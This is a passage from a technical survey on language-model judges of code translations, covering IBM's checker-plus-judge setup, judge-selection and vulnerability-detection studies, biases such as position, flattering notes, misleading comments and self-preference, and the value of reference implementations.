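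One possible explanation is that the column counts identical answers without allowing for the swap. A judge that answers "first" both times would then count as agreeing, even though it has switched translations, while one that answers "first" and then "second" would count as disagreeing, even though it has chosen the same translation twice. Low values would then mostly be a good sign. This would also explain why Llama 2 has the highest agreement on translations, 78.7%, when its accuracy of 36% is close to guessing. Llama 2's result isn't proof, because a judge that nearly always declares a draw would get similar numbers under either definition, and the study records unreadable answers as draws.

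The table doesn't give enough information to calculate the true swap consistency. Neither the lower bounds of 15% to 31% nor the agreement column shows whether the judges were consistent.

### IBM's combination of checkers and a judge

IBM compares successive versions of its COBOL-to-Java translator without reference implementations. Experts would have to write the references and update them whenever the planned Java classes change, and a correct translation may still differ from them. Froimovich and colleagues combine the judge with analytic checkers, which are programs that test for specific faults:

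- Syntactic checks find empty output, endlessly repeated text and Java that doesn't parse.
- A variable check confirms that the Java reads and writes every variable that the COBOL reads and writes. It ignores how many times, because comparing the counts raised too many false alarms.
- A procedure check looks for a Java method call with the right parameters wherever the COBOL calls another paragraph.
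- A middleware check lists the calls to databases and transaction systems in both programs and lines up the two lists with an algorithm from protein research. A COBOL call without a partner is an omission, and a Java call without one is an invention.

The checkers are precise, but they detect only a narrow range of errors. A translation can use all the right variables and still compute the wrong values, as translation A of `largest` does for arrays of negative numbers.

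To demonstrate the combination, the researchers put three faults into the Java translation of a COBOL paragraph that saves a customer record:

| Fault | Checkers | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| The code reads the customer number from an undeclared variable | found | missed |
| It catches the wrong type of exception | missed | found |
| It asks for a memory dump on failure, which the COBOL rules out | found | missed |

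The judge even labeled the third fault, an incorrect call, as equivalent to the COBOL. It also flagged the use of variables before they had a value, which wasn't a real problem. It gave the translation 5 out of 7, meaning minor errors that take minimal effort to fix. The Java doesn't compile, but the score is defensible as a measure of repair effort, since each fault takes a few characters to correct. The judge may have missed some of the faults because its prompt is specifically about the correctness of the control flow.

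One example can't establish error rates. The judge and the checkers can also disagree about which translator is better. In one comparison of two models, ptv23 and wca4z23, the two scored about equally on the syntactic checks, and ptv23 did better on the middleware checks. The judge put ptv23 slightly ahead on one set of programs and behind on another. Froimovich and colleagues present this as a case for an engineer to investigate and don't say which assessment was right.

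The paper validates its judge in two ways. In the first, experts score a sample of translations and explain their scores, and the team adjusts the prompt so that the judge agrees more closely with them. In the second, the team produces three versions of a translation in decreasing order of quality and checks whether the judge's scores follow that order. The second test needs no expert scores, but errors added on purpose may be easier to spot than a translator's own mistakes, as Mahmud found for circuit designs. The paper gives no figure for how often the judge passes either test. Such figures are rare for other kinds of checks too. Of the 34 C-to-Rust translators that Hassnain surveyed, only one has a reported test of its own correctness check.

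### Choosing a judge with 25 labelled samples

*Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina and colleagues, 2025), from another IBM team, presents SparseAlign, a method for choosing between judges when experts have little time to label examples. The team tested it on explanations of COBOL code, not translations, but a team with a few expert ratings of translations could apply it in the same way.

Six models explained the same 25 pieces of COBOL, and seven experts divided the pieces among themselves, so only one expert rated each piece. SparseAlign ranks the models by their average expert score and treats very close averages as ties. It breaks ties by a vote in which each expert's weight is the share of pieces they rated. Two models tied for first place at 5.08 out of 7. One expert, who had rated ten of the 25 pieces, decided the vote, which went 0.56 to 0.44. The margin of 0.12 became the confidence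 in that preference.

The method then measures how far a judge's ranking and scores are from the experts':

alignment = 1 − ½ × (rank disagreement + score error)

Rank disagreement is the share of model pairs that the judge orders differently from the experts, with less weight for pairs where the experts' preference was uncertain. Score error is the average gap between the judge's and the experts' mean scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper lets the relative weight of the two terms vary, and its results are consistent with equal weights.

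Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.76 and Llama 3 405B scored 0.74. A simulated judge that gave random scores got 0.589, so both models were less than halfway from random to perfect. A copy of the expert ratings with 10% of them changed by one point scored 0.866.

The method also treats most of the experts' ranking as more certain than it is. It reduces the weight only of pairs within a tied group and counts all other pairs as certain, including a pair of models that averaged 4.80 and 4.52. That gap of 0.28 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.34 if the ratings are independent. In addition, no combination of the 15 pairs and their published weights produces the two real judges' rank disagreements of 0.30 and 0.38. A difference of 0.02 in alignment is therefore not a sound basis for choosing one judge over the other.

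### Finding vulnerabilities in translations

A translation can behave correctly on ordinary inputs and still lose a protection against attack. In *When Code Crosses Borders*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had five models translate 720 security-related files from Java, PHP, C and C++ into Python, Go or Rust, producing 6,000 translations. Depending on the model, 28.6% to 45.0% of the translations of secure programs introduced a vulnerability. Security researchers made the final decisions with help from an automated judge.

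The judge has three stages. Several models first assess a translation separately, each given an annotated example of the same type of weakness. The system then compares their assessments. If they conflict, a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, evaluates the arguments and decides.

The team tested this judge and four other tools on 60 translations into Python that people had labelled by hand. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are vulnerable, recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the tool flags, and F1 combines the two:

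F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge system | 82.6% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| Bandit | 50.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% |
| VulnHunter | 73.3% | 44.0% | 55.0% |
| Semgrep | 52.2% | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| CodeQL | 77.8% | 29.2% | 42.5% |

The judge's figures are consistent with finding 19 of 25 vulnerabilities and raising four false alarms. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 57% to 89%. The comparison with the other tools is also uneven, because the judge was given the type of weakness to look for and the source program, while the tools ran with their standard rules. The test covers only vulnerabilities in Python code, so it doesn't validate the system's verdicts on Rust or Go, or on functional correctness.

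The judge assesses one translation at a time, but its error rates indicate how well it could compare translation models. It catches 76% of vulnerable translations and wrongly flags about 11% of safe ones (4 of 35). If these rates held for every model, the real gap of 16.4 percentage points between the best and worst models would appear as 10.6 points. If the rates differed between models, the apparent gap could be larger or smaller.

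### Pairwise comparison in 2026

He et al. found only two studies of judges for translated code in the literature up to August 2025, and little has been published since. Only one paper from 2026 appears to have a model compare two translations of the same program, and it uses the comparison to improve a translator rather than evaluate one. No published study seems to have tested a current model on pairs of translations labeled by test results.

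*Bridging Functional Correctness and Runtime Efficiency Gaps in LLM-Based Code Translation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SwiftTrans, a system that generates ten translations of a program and uses a small trained judge to choose one. Because translations of the same program may differ in only a few tokens, the judge is given the source program and a list of the edits that turn one translation into the other. It then judges whether the edited version is an improvement.

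The training pairs come from running the code. A fast, correct translation ranks above a slow, correct one, and both rank above an incorrect one. Each pair appears in both directions, and the training minimises

L = −½ × [log P("Yes" | source, worse → better) + log P("No" | source, better → worse)]

The loss is low only if the judge accepts the edit that improves the program and rejects the reverse edit, so a judge that gives the same answer to both has a high loss. This trains the judge to resist order effects, whereas the swap rule corrects for them afterwards.

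To save calls, SwiftTrans compares the first two translations, keeps the winner, compares it with the third, and so on. That takes nine comparisons for ten translations instead of 45, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best translation. If the judge picks the single best translation in 90% of the comparisons that include it, that translation is the final winner only 59% of the time on average. Showing the edits would probably help less when comparing a new translator with a baseline from another system. The two versions of `largest`, for example, have almost no lines in common. Zhang and colleagues evaluate translators by running the code and measuring its correctness and speed.

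Other work tests parts of what a judge of translations has to do. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, showed models two human-written solutions to a contest problem and asked whether they were functionally equivalent. The solutions were in C++, Java or Python, and neither was a translation of the other. When both were in the same language, OpenAI's o4-mini recognised 80% to 84% of the equivalent pairs and 83% to 93% of the non-equivalent pairs. Llama 3.1 8B called nearly every pair equivalent and recognised only 4% to 7% of the non-equivalent ones.

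The models wrongly accepted more pairs as equivalent on harder problems, and o4-mini's verdicts changed substantially between identical runs. Sun and colleagues conclude that current models are unreliable at judging equivalence, both within and across languages. Their evidence on newer models is limited because they examined Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash on cases that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong. They label two solutions as equivalent if both pass the tests, so a judge that spots a difference the tests miss is marked wrong.

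*CRUSTPairs* (2026) proposes training a model on matching C and Rust solutions so that it can flag translations that drift from their source, without tests. The paper measures such models by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The result was 0.98 on the easiest pairs but 0.55 on pairs with different structures. Translations may be easier to compare than independent solutions because they usually keep more of the source program's structure. However, finding the right match is a coarser task than noticing that one multiplication overflows.

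Readability seems to help little in finding correct translations. In *SEDCoT* (2026), which translates COBOL into C, twelve computer science students and a language model rated the readability of the translations. The model gave those from a rule-based tool an average of 1.47 and every other group at least 3.17, so it could recognise very clumsy code. But among the model-written translations, readability was largely independent of correctness, measured by the share of tests passed.

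## Biases of judges when they compare code

A judge is biased when something that affects neither the behaviour nor the quality of the code shifts its verdicts in a consistent direction. Examples include the order of the two translations, the name of the model that wrote one of them, and a comment saying that an expert wrote the code. Random error also changes verdicts, but not in a consistent direction.

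To test for a bias, researchers change one such feature, have the judge compare the same pairs again, and count the verdicts that change. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, 12 verdicts change in favor of the altered answer and 2 change against it. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on the question in the prompt. If someone renames the variable `best` to `qzkvwm` in the line-by-line translation of `largest`, the function returns the same values but is harder to read. A judge should mark it down for this when asked which translation is better Rust, but not when asked which one behaves like the C program.

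### Notes about one of the answers

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used the pairs of answers from CodeJudgeBench, in which exactly one answer is correct. It added a short note describing the two answers to the prompt and left the answers unchanged. In the "refined" condition, for example, the note described the first answer as a revision edited for clarity and correctness and the second as the unrefined draft. The study used eleven such notes and counts the order of the answers as a twelfth bias. The correct answer came first in one run and second in another, so each description in a note applied to the correct answer in one run and to the wrong answer in the other.

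These are the accuracies on code generation for two of the judges, with some of the notes:

| What the prompt said about the first answer | Qwen3-4B, correct answer first | Qwen3-4B, correct answer second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5% | 75.4% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| A refined revision | 76.7% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 16.8% |
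| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7% | 71.7% | 78.1% | 23.9% |
| Comes from a well-known model | 70.0% | 75.7% | 66.1% | 38.7% |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 67.4% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 46.2% |
| 90% of developers preferred this style | 61.3% | 76.0% | 58.3% | 47.2% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 30.4% | 72.1% |

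The first row shows only position bias. Qwen3-4B leans towards the second answer and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B towards the first, so a team can't assume that one model's bias applies to another. Jiang and colleagues also found order effects of up to 14 points in much stronger judges.

The "refined" note raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 67.5% to 76.7% when it described the correct answer and cut it from 75.4% to 65.5% when it described the wrong one. Averaged over the two runs, accuracy hardly changed (71.5% without the note and 71.1% with it). What changed was how often the judge picked the first answer:

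share of first answers picked = ½ × [accuracy with the correct answer first + (1 − accuracy with the correct answer second)]

The share of judgments favouring whichever answer had the flattering label rose from 46% to 56%. Average accuracy alone would not show this shift.

Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B has an average accuracy of 52.6%, which is close to guessing, and the notes largely determine whether it picks the first or second answer. It picks the first answer 58% of the time without a note, 92% when the note praises the answer's tone, and 29% when the note calls the answer long. The note about tone also raised its repeatability from 59% to 86% but lowered its average accuracy to 50.5%, so anyone who checked the judge only by running it twice would have thought the note improved it.

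The notes had more effect on pairs that were hard to judge. On code repair with the correct answer first, "refined" raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 3 points on easy pairs and 19 on hard ones. Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B assigned to the correct answer in one hard pair where that answer came first. It was 0.012 without a note and 0.707 with the sentence about a confident tone.

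The experiment has some limits. The last row of the table shows the effect of a note that calls an answer long, which is little evidence of how judges treat length itself. A note that someone has edited an answer for correctness would be relevant evidence if true. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 49% of the code-generation comparisons, and the accuracies cover only those. Both models are also very small, with 4 and 3 billion parameters, and few teams would choose either as a judge.

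The third judge, an unspecified version of GPT, was tested only with the correct answer first. On code generation, its reported accuracy is 80.0% without a note, 89.2% with the "refined" note and 70.0% with the note about length. On test generation, its accuracy falls from 77.5% to 61.0% when the note mentions rich formatting and trivia.

The study's GPT results, which would be its most important, can't be independent measurements. Each overall accuracy in the GPT table is exactly the Qwen3-4B figure plus a constant, which is 12.48 points for code generation, 8.50 for code repair and 19.03 for test generation. The figures for easy, medium and hard pairs follow the same rule with other constants, except that every sum above 97.5 appears as 97.50. All 144 figures in the table fit this pattern. The eleven notes would not change two different models' accuracy by the same amounts to a hundredth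 of a point, so the study provides evidence about its two small judges but not about larger ones.

### Comments, names and unused code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on larger models. They changed the code's text instead of describing it in the prompt. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong human-written solution per problem. They removed the original comments, then made six kinds of change that don't affect what the program does. Six models then judged each program separately as correct or incorrect, without a reference.

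Averaging the published figures over the five languages gives these results for two of the judges. The first row shows how many programs they accepted as correct, and the others show the change in percentage points:

| Change to the program | GPT-4o, correct code accepted | GPT-4o, wrong code accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct code accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
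| None | 86.5% | 40.5% | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| The comment "correct code" | +6.3 | +11.0 | +16.2 | +16.8 |
| A comment that an expert wrote it | +1.3 | +2.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| A comment that a beginner wrote it | −5.2 | −6.3 | −12.4 | −6.2 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | −24.5 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −5.8 |
| Random 24-letter variable names | −0.3 | +4.5 | +5.3 | +10.0 |
| One function that is never called | −4.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +2.1 |

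The two-word comment "correct code" had far more effect than a sentence about the author's expertise. All six judges accepted more programs in every language when that comment was present. A translator's comment above each function saying "same behaviour as the C version" would be the same kind of claim.

Misleading comments distorted the verdicts most. In one of the paper's examples, the judge repeated a false comment in its reasoning and used it to reject correct code. Translations can pick up such comments from the source program, since old code often has comments that nobody updated when the code changed. A false comment makes code harder to maintain, so a judge could legitimately mark it down when assessing quality, but the prompt here asked only about correctness.

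Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones. Misleading comments changed Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 19.1 points on average, and the 8B version's by 11.7. However, the 8B model accepted only 12% to 28% of the correct programs to begin with, so its acceptance rate had less room to fall.

Two follow-up experiments with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python suggest that the model favors longer code. It was more lenient when variables had random names of two or more letters than when they had their original, readable names, and the effect grew as the random names got longer. Adding eight uncalled functions raised the share of correct programs it accepted from 80% to 89%, and the share of wrong ones from 37% to 53%. The added functions were correct solutions to other problems, so their quality may also have affected its judgments.

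Although these judges saw one program at a time, the figures give a rough idea of the effect on a win rate. Suppose two equally good programs go to such a judge separately, and the accepted one wins if it accepts only one. With ties counted as half, the first program's win rate is

½ + ½ × (acceptance rate of the first − acceptance rate of the second)

If only the first program has the comment "correct code", its win rate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about 0.58 instead of 0.50. With GPT-4o, a correct program with misleading comments would have a win rate of only 0.38 against a correct one without them. The study doesn't test judges that compare the two programs side by side, which might react more or less strongly to the comments.

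In one attempted mitigation, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote test cases and then worked through the Python code with them, without running anything. The average shift fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 for wrong ones. The mitigation helped most with misleading comments, which now reduced the acceptance of correct code by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. But the comment "correct code" still raised the acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 before, and of wrong ones by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7. Accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

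### Why preferring one's own code may be justified

A model that usually prefers its own code to another model's may be biased, or its code may be better. The preference rate alone doesn't distinguish the two, but test results can help. Crupi and colleagues used them to show that GPT-4-turbo's self-preference was negligible.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks whose answers they could check, including the Python problems in MBPP+, which have test suites. Eleven models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own solutions with those of seven fixed opponents. Each judge saw both orders without the authors' names and could declare a tie. The researchers then kept the pairs in which exactly one solution passed the tests and computed two rates:

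justified share = (own code preferred and passing) / (own code preferred)

harmful rate = (own code preferred although only the other passes) / (only the other passes)

The paper reports these averages over the seven opponents for code. It also measured the harmful rate when the judge reasoned step by step before the verdict, and when a related model trained for long reasoning took its place:

| Judge | Justified share | Harmful rate, verdict only | Harmful rate, step by step | Harmful rate, related reasoning model |
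|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5% | 65.4% | 21.1% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 44.1% | 34.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 47.7% | 32.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.3% | 53.6% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.6% | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.1% | 62.7% | not tested | not tested |

When the stronger models preferred their own code, it was usually the code that passed. This makes much of their self-preference reasonable, but it doesn't show that they are unbiased. Suppose a judge always picks its own code without reading the other answer, and its code is the passing one in 85% of the pairs. Then 85% of its self-preferences would be justified, about the same share as for Qwen2.5 72B.

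The harmful rate doesn't have this problem, and it is high. Qwen2.5 32B picked the correct solution in 75% of all mixed pairs, but when its own code was the one that failed, it still preferred that code half the time. This doesn't prove favouritism either, because a model that misread the task while writing its solution may misread it again as a judge, and would then prefer any program with the same mistake, whoever wrote it. Tasks on which a strong model fails are also harder than average. One way to separate these causes is to check whether an unrelated judge of similar ability makes the same mistakes on the same pairs.

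Reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate for every judge in the table that was tested this way. The step-by-step column is a fair comparison because the same model judges its own code in both cases. The last column is less clear because the reasoning models judged code they had written themselves, and their mistakes may have been easier to spot.

The exact figures also need some caution because the paper's two rates contradict each other in places. Gemma 2 27B has a justified share of 100% against four of its seven opponents, which would mean that it never preferred its own failing code, but its harmful rates against the same four range from 23% to 50%.

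### Self-preference when neither answer is better

Test labels can't reveal self-preference when both programs pass, and for good translators most pairs are of this kind. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked at pairs of equal quality, though only 3% of their 100 tasks involved code. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers from 20 other models out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones in both orders. Its bias is

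bias = (share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times) − (the same share for an answer by one third party against another)

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for third-party answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19% for its own answers and 42% for third-party ones. A team therefore can't correct for this bias by assuming that judges always inflate the scores of their own answers.

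Subtracting the third-party share doesn't remove a judge's general preferences, such as favouring long answers, although the researchers intend it to. They count each third-party pair twice, once with each answer as the target. A consistent verdict is a success in one case and a failure in the other, so the share is always half the proportion of consistent verdicts, whatever style the judge favours. If LongCat favours long answers and also writes them, the whole effect of that preference remains in its score. For a win rate, it hardly matters whether the judge favours its own work or a style that its work happens to have, because the translator gains the same advantage either way.

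In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) give evidence that style is part of the cause. They compared the win rate each judge gave its own answers with the rate given by a panel of three models from other families. On general instructions, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the panel gave them 54.5%. Qwen's slight preference for its own answers is no sign of bias, since the panel preferred them more.

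The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, overrated its own answers by 18.7 points in comparisons with the 70B version. After another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same catchy style, this bias fell to 7.2 points. The 70B version's bias toward its own answers fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points. The tasks were general instructions from AlpacaEval, few of which involve code.

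### A judge related to one of the translators

The studies above test whether a judge favours its own output. When translators are evaluated, the judge and the new translator are more commonly different models from the same family, while the baseline is a model from another family or a rule-based tool. None of these studies measures whether a judge favours code from other models in its family, but models in a family often have similar training data and styles, so they may well share preferences and blind spots.

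The unsigned `add` function shows how a judge could share a translator's error. Suppose the candidate writes `a + b` because its model fails to account for wraparound in the C version, while the baseline writes `a.wrapping_add(b)`. A judge from the candidate's model family may make the same error and prefer the shorter version. It would do so in either order, even with the authorship hidden, and for any other translator that wrote `a + b`.

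The effect on the win rate depends on how often each kind of pair occurs. In the earlier example, the candidate alone is correct on 18% of programs, the baseline alone on 8%, and the two tie on the other 74%. Let a be how often the judge picks the candidate when only the candidate is correct, h how often it picks the candidate when only the baseline is correct, and q the candidate's win rate on the tied programs. Then

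win rate = 0.18a + 0.08h + 0.74q

| Judge | a | h | q | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to either translator | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Excuses the candidate's errors | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Also prefers its style on tied programs | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

Qwen2.5 32B without reasoning has a harmful rate of about h = 0.5. Even a rate that high adds only 0.03, because the baseline is rarely the only correct translation. A mild preference on tied programs adds 0.07. Studies with test labels measure h but not this preference, which is probably the larger part of the problem. If a judge treated tied translations as LongCat treated equal answers to general questions, q would be at least 0.74 and would add about 0.18 by itself.

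When both translators belong to the judge's model family, bias toward that family's style affects both sides and may largely cancel out. Errors that the judge misses because it shares the translators' blind spots don't cancel out if one translator makes them more often. If only the baseline translator belongs to the judge's family, any bias toward that family works against the new translator and could hide a real improvement.

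### Matching remedies to biases

Showing each pair in both orders deals only with position bias. A label, comment, variable name or familiar style moves with its translation, so it has a similar effect in either position. In the study by Moon and colleagues, comments changed verdicts on single programs, where there is no order to swap. The harmful self-preference in the table above remained after each pair was judged in both orders. Judging more programs doesn't remove these biases either.

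The simplest additional remedy is to hide where each translation came from. The prompt can call the translations A and B and leave out model names, version numbers and any mention of revision. This removes the kind of labels that Zhao and colleagues tested, but nothing the judge needs to compare the code. It doesn't remove self-preference, which the judges in the study by Chen, Wei and colleagues showed without being told who wrote the code. Telling the two small Qwen judges that the first answer came from their own family changed how often they picked it by less than one point on code generation, and made them pick it 2 to 4 points less often on test generation. The code itself can also reveal its origin, since C2Rust's raw pointers and `unsafe` blocks, for example, are easy to recognise.

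Removing all comments from both translations would eliminate four of the six changes in Moon and colleagues' study, including the two most harmful. But comments can also help a judge understand the code, and removing them lowered average accuracy by one point in Jiang and colleagues' tests. That loss may be acceptable when the question is about behaviour. A judge of quality needs the comments, since a Rust programmer would normally expect one explaining why each `unsafe` block is sound. A team that cares about both can ask two questions and strip the comments only for the one about behaviour.

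A code formatter can give both translations the same layout without changing what they do. Differences in variable names and unused code are harder to remove. Renaming every variable to `v1`, `v2` and so on treats both translations alike, but it removes information the judge could use. Deleting functions that nothing calls is safe in a complete program but not in a library, whose functions are meant to be called by other programs. Having a model rewrite both translations in one style, as in the experiment with general text, goes further but could introduce or repair bugs. None of the studies tests these steps specifically on code.

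Yang and colleagues had judges choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. For translations, a majority vote would be risky, because a neat but wrong program could lose on accuracy and win on the other four. Separate questions are still useful if correctness decides the winner and the others only break ties.

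Using judges from several families reduces the bias from preferences that the families don't share. Suppose that on tied programs two unrelated judges each pick the candidate half the time, independently, and a related judge picks it 60% of the time. Averaging their three win rates gives 0.533, so a third of the bias remains. A majority vote gives 0.55, because the related judge decides the result whenever the other two disagree, which is half the time. Leaving out the related judge removes its bias.

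The best evidence for mixed panels comes from the general instructions in *Beyond the Surface*. The three-family panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs and gave the stronger model a win rate of 66%, compared with the humans' 63%. But all six judges in Moon and colleagues' study became more lenient when the words "correct code" appeared, so a vote among them would probably have been more lenient too.

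## What a reference implementation adds

Without a reference, a judge has to work out what a program should do and then decide whether the code does it. If the prompt also contains a correct program in the target language, the judge can look for places where the candidate behaves differently. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce code from language-modelling research, gives its judge both programs and instructs it to look for subtle deviations, such as off-by-one errors and missing checks.

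A difference from the reference may be a fault, or it may be another valid way to do the same job. Here is a faithful Rust reference for the `largest` function:

```rust
fn largest(xs: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    xs.iter().copied().max().unwrap_or(0).max(0)
}
```

Translation A differs from the reference only in lacking the final `.max(0)`, which makes it wrong for arrays of negative numbers. A judge will find this fault if it works out what the call is for. If it goes by resemblance instead, it will choose A with more confidence than it did without the reference, because B, the faithful translation, shares almost no lines with the reference.

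### One function in four versions

Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, illustrate the problem with a Python function that sorts the letters of each word in a sentence and keeps the words in order. The reference is equivalent to this:

```python
def sort_letters(sentence):
    words = sentence.split(' ')
    return ' '.join(''.join(sorted(w)) for w in words)
```

They score four other versions of it:

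- The nearly right version omits the inner `''.join`, so each sorted word remains a list of letters.
- The empty version contains only `pass`.
- The renamed version is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of one variable.
- The version with another method is also correct, but goes through the sentence character by character.

| Method | Nearly right | Empty | Renamed | Another method |
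|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.779 | 0.010 | 0.858 | 0.231 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.852 | 0.052 | 0.983 | 0.851 |
| ICE-Score with the reference (0 to 4) | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| ICE-Score without it | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| CodeJudge verdict, with or without it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CodeJudge fault score, with or without it | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

BLEU scores the nearly right version far above the correct one that uses another method, and CodeBLEU scores it 0.001 higher. But the nearly right version is close to correct only as text. Its outer call to Python's `join`, which accepts only strings, stops the function with an error on every input.

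ICE-Score is an earlier judging method that asks a model for a single score. Adding the reference correctly lowered its score for the empty function from 2 to 0, but also raised its score for the function that always crashes from 2 to 3, the same as a correct version. Tong and Zhang criticise the scores without the reference because the crashing function, which is nearly right, scores the same as the empty one. But those scores are better for choosing the correct program from a pair, since both correct versions rank above both wrong ones.

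### How CodeJudge works

CodeJudge has one method for yes-or-no verdicts and another for scores. For a verdict, the model first lists what the task requires, checks the code against that list and reports anything missing. In a second prompt, the model receives only this report and answers yes or no.

The first prompt also forbids the model from writing a corrected version. In a trial with a different prompt, the model noticed that a function was empty, wrote the missing code, and then concluded that the function was consistent with the reference.

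For a score, the model lists the faults it finds and rates their severity. The score is then

score = 1 − min(100, 5 × small + 50 × major + 100 × fatal) / 100

where "small", "major" and "fatal" are the numbers of faults of each kind. A missed edge case is small, a logic error is major, and unfinished code or a call to an undefined function is fatal. Missing imports and inefficient code cost nothing. The weights are too lenient for judging whether a translation is faithful. If the judge classed the fault in translation A of `largest` as a missed edge case, A would score 0.95.

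Tong and Zhang's catalogue of differences also includes the rule that a judge should not penalize code for using a different algorithm. This rule is particularly important for a judge that has a reference, but the prompt printed in the paper leaves it out.

### Results with and without the reference

Tong and Zhang tested CodeJudge on generated code, with English task descriptions. On three datasets, test results provided the labels. These are the accuracies of yes-or-no verdicts with GPT-3.5 as the judge:

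| Dataset | Plain prompt, no reference | Plain prompt, reference | CodeJudge, no reference | CodeJudge, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X (introductory tasks, five languages) | 65.2% | 76.0% | 73.1% | 80.6% |
| APPS (100 competition problems) | 40.3% | 52.7% | 57.0% | 68.3% |
| BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that use libraries) | 41.7% | 65.8% | 54.6% | 74.6% |

The paper's headline figures, 80.56% with a reference implementation and 73.13% without, are comparable because both come from the same judge on the same HumanEval-X tasks. The reference adds 7 points there, 11 on APPS and 20 on BigCodeBench. It also helps more than CodeJudge's careful procedure does. On each dataset, a simpler method with the reference beat CodeJudge without it. On APPS, that method was ICE-Score, which scored 60%.

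Some of the 20-point gain on BigCodeBench comes from correcting a judge that was biased toward accepting or rejecting programs. CodeJudge's verdicts there had a correlation of 0.317 with the test results without the reference and 0.392 with it, a modest improvement. A judge with a correlation of 0.317 that accepted the same share of programs as the tests would be right at least 66% of the time. Without the reference, CodeJudge was right only 54.6% of the time, so it must have accepted far too many programs or far too few. In a pairwise comparison, this bias affects both programs and largely cancels out, so the reference would probably add less.

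The benefit also depends on the judge. Averaged over the five languages of HumanEval-X, the reference added 4.5 points for CodeLlama 34B, 2.9 for Llama 3 8B and only 2.0 for Llama 3 70B, the most accurate of the four judges. On BigCodeBench, the reference still raised Llama 3 70B's correlation from 0.298 to 0.440.

For the same model on APPS, the paper gives two correlations without the reference, 0.153 in the main text and 0.359 in the appendix. The lower figure is identical to GPT-3.5's result, so it is probably a copying error. If the appendix is right, the reference raised the correlation only from 0.359 to 0.391.

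On the fourth dataset, CoNaLa, including the reference lowered the judges' agreement with human ratings. CoNaLa has 472 Python tasks from the programming site Stack Overflow, and developers rated how useful each generated snippet was. CodeJudge's rank correlation with these ratings fell from 0.538 to 0.457 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, and by 0.02 to 0.06 with the other three judges. ICE-Score's correlation fell from 0.462 to 0.253.

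Tong and Zhang suspect that the judges paid too much attention to differences from the reference. The labels may also contribute, because a snippet can differ from the reference and still be useful. A reference therefore seems to help more with judging whether code is correct than with judging how good it is.

Careful prompting alone helped little in a later test. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* tried a prompt called "slow thinking", Tong and Zhang's name for their approach, without a reference. With that prompt, GPT-4-turbo's judgments of Java code agreed with the test results at a kappa of 0.15, compared with 0.21 for its best prompt.

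### References that the judge writes itself

If nobody has written a reference, the judge can write one. Zheng and colleagues tried this in 2023, after noticing that GPT-4 misjudged answers to simple maths problems it could solve when asked separately, because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it.

They had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct:

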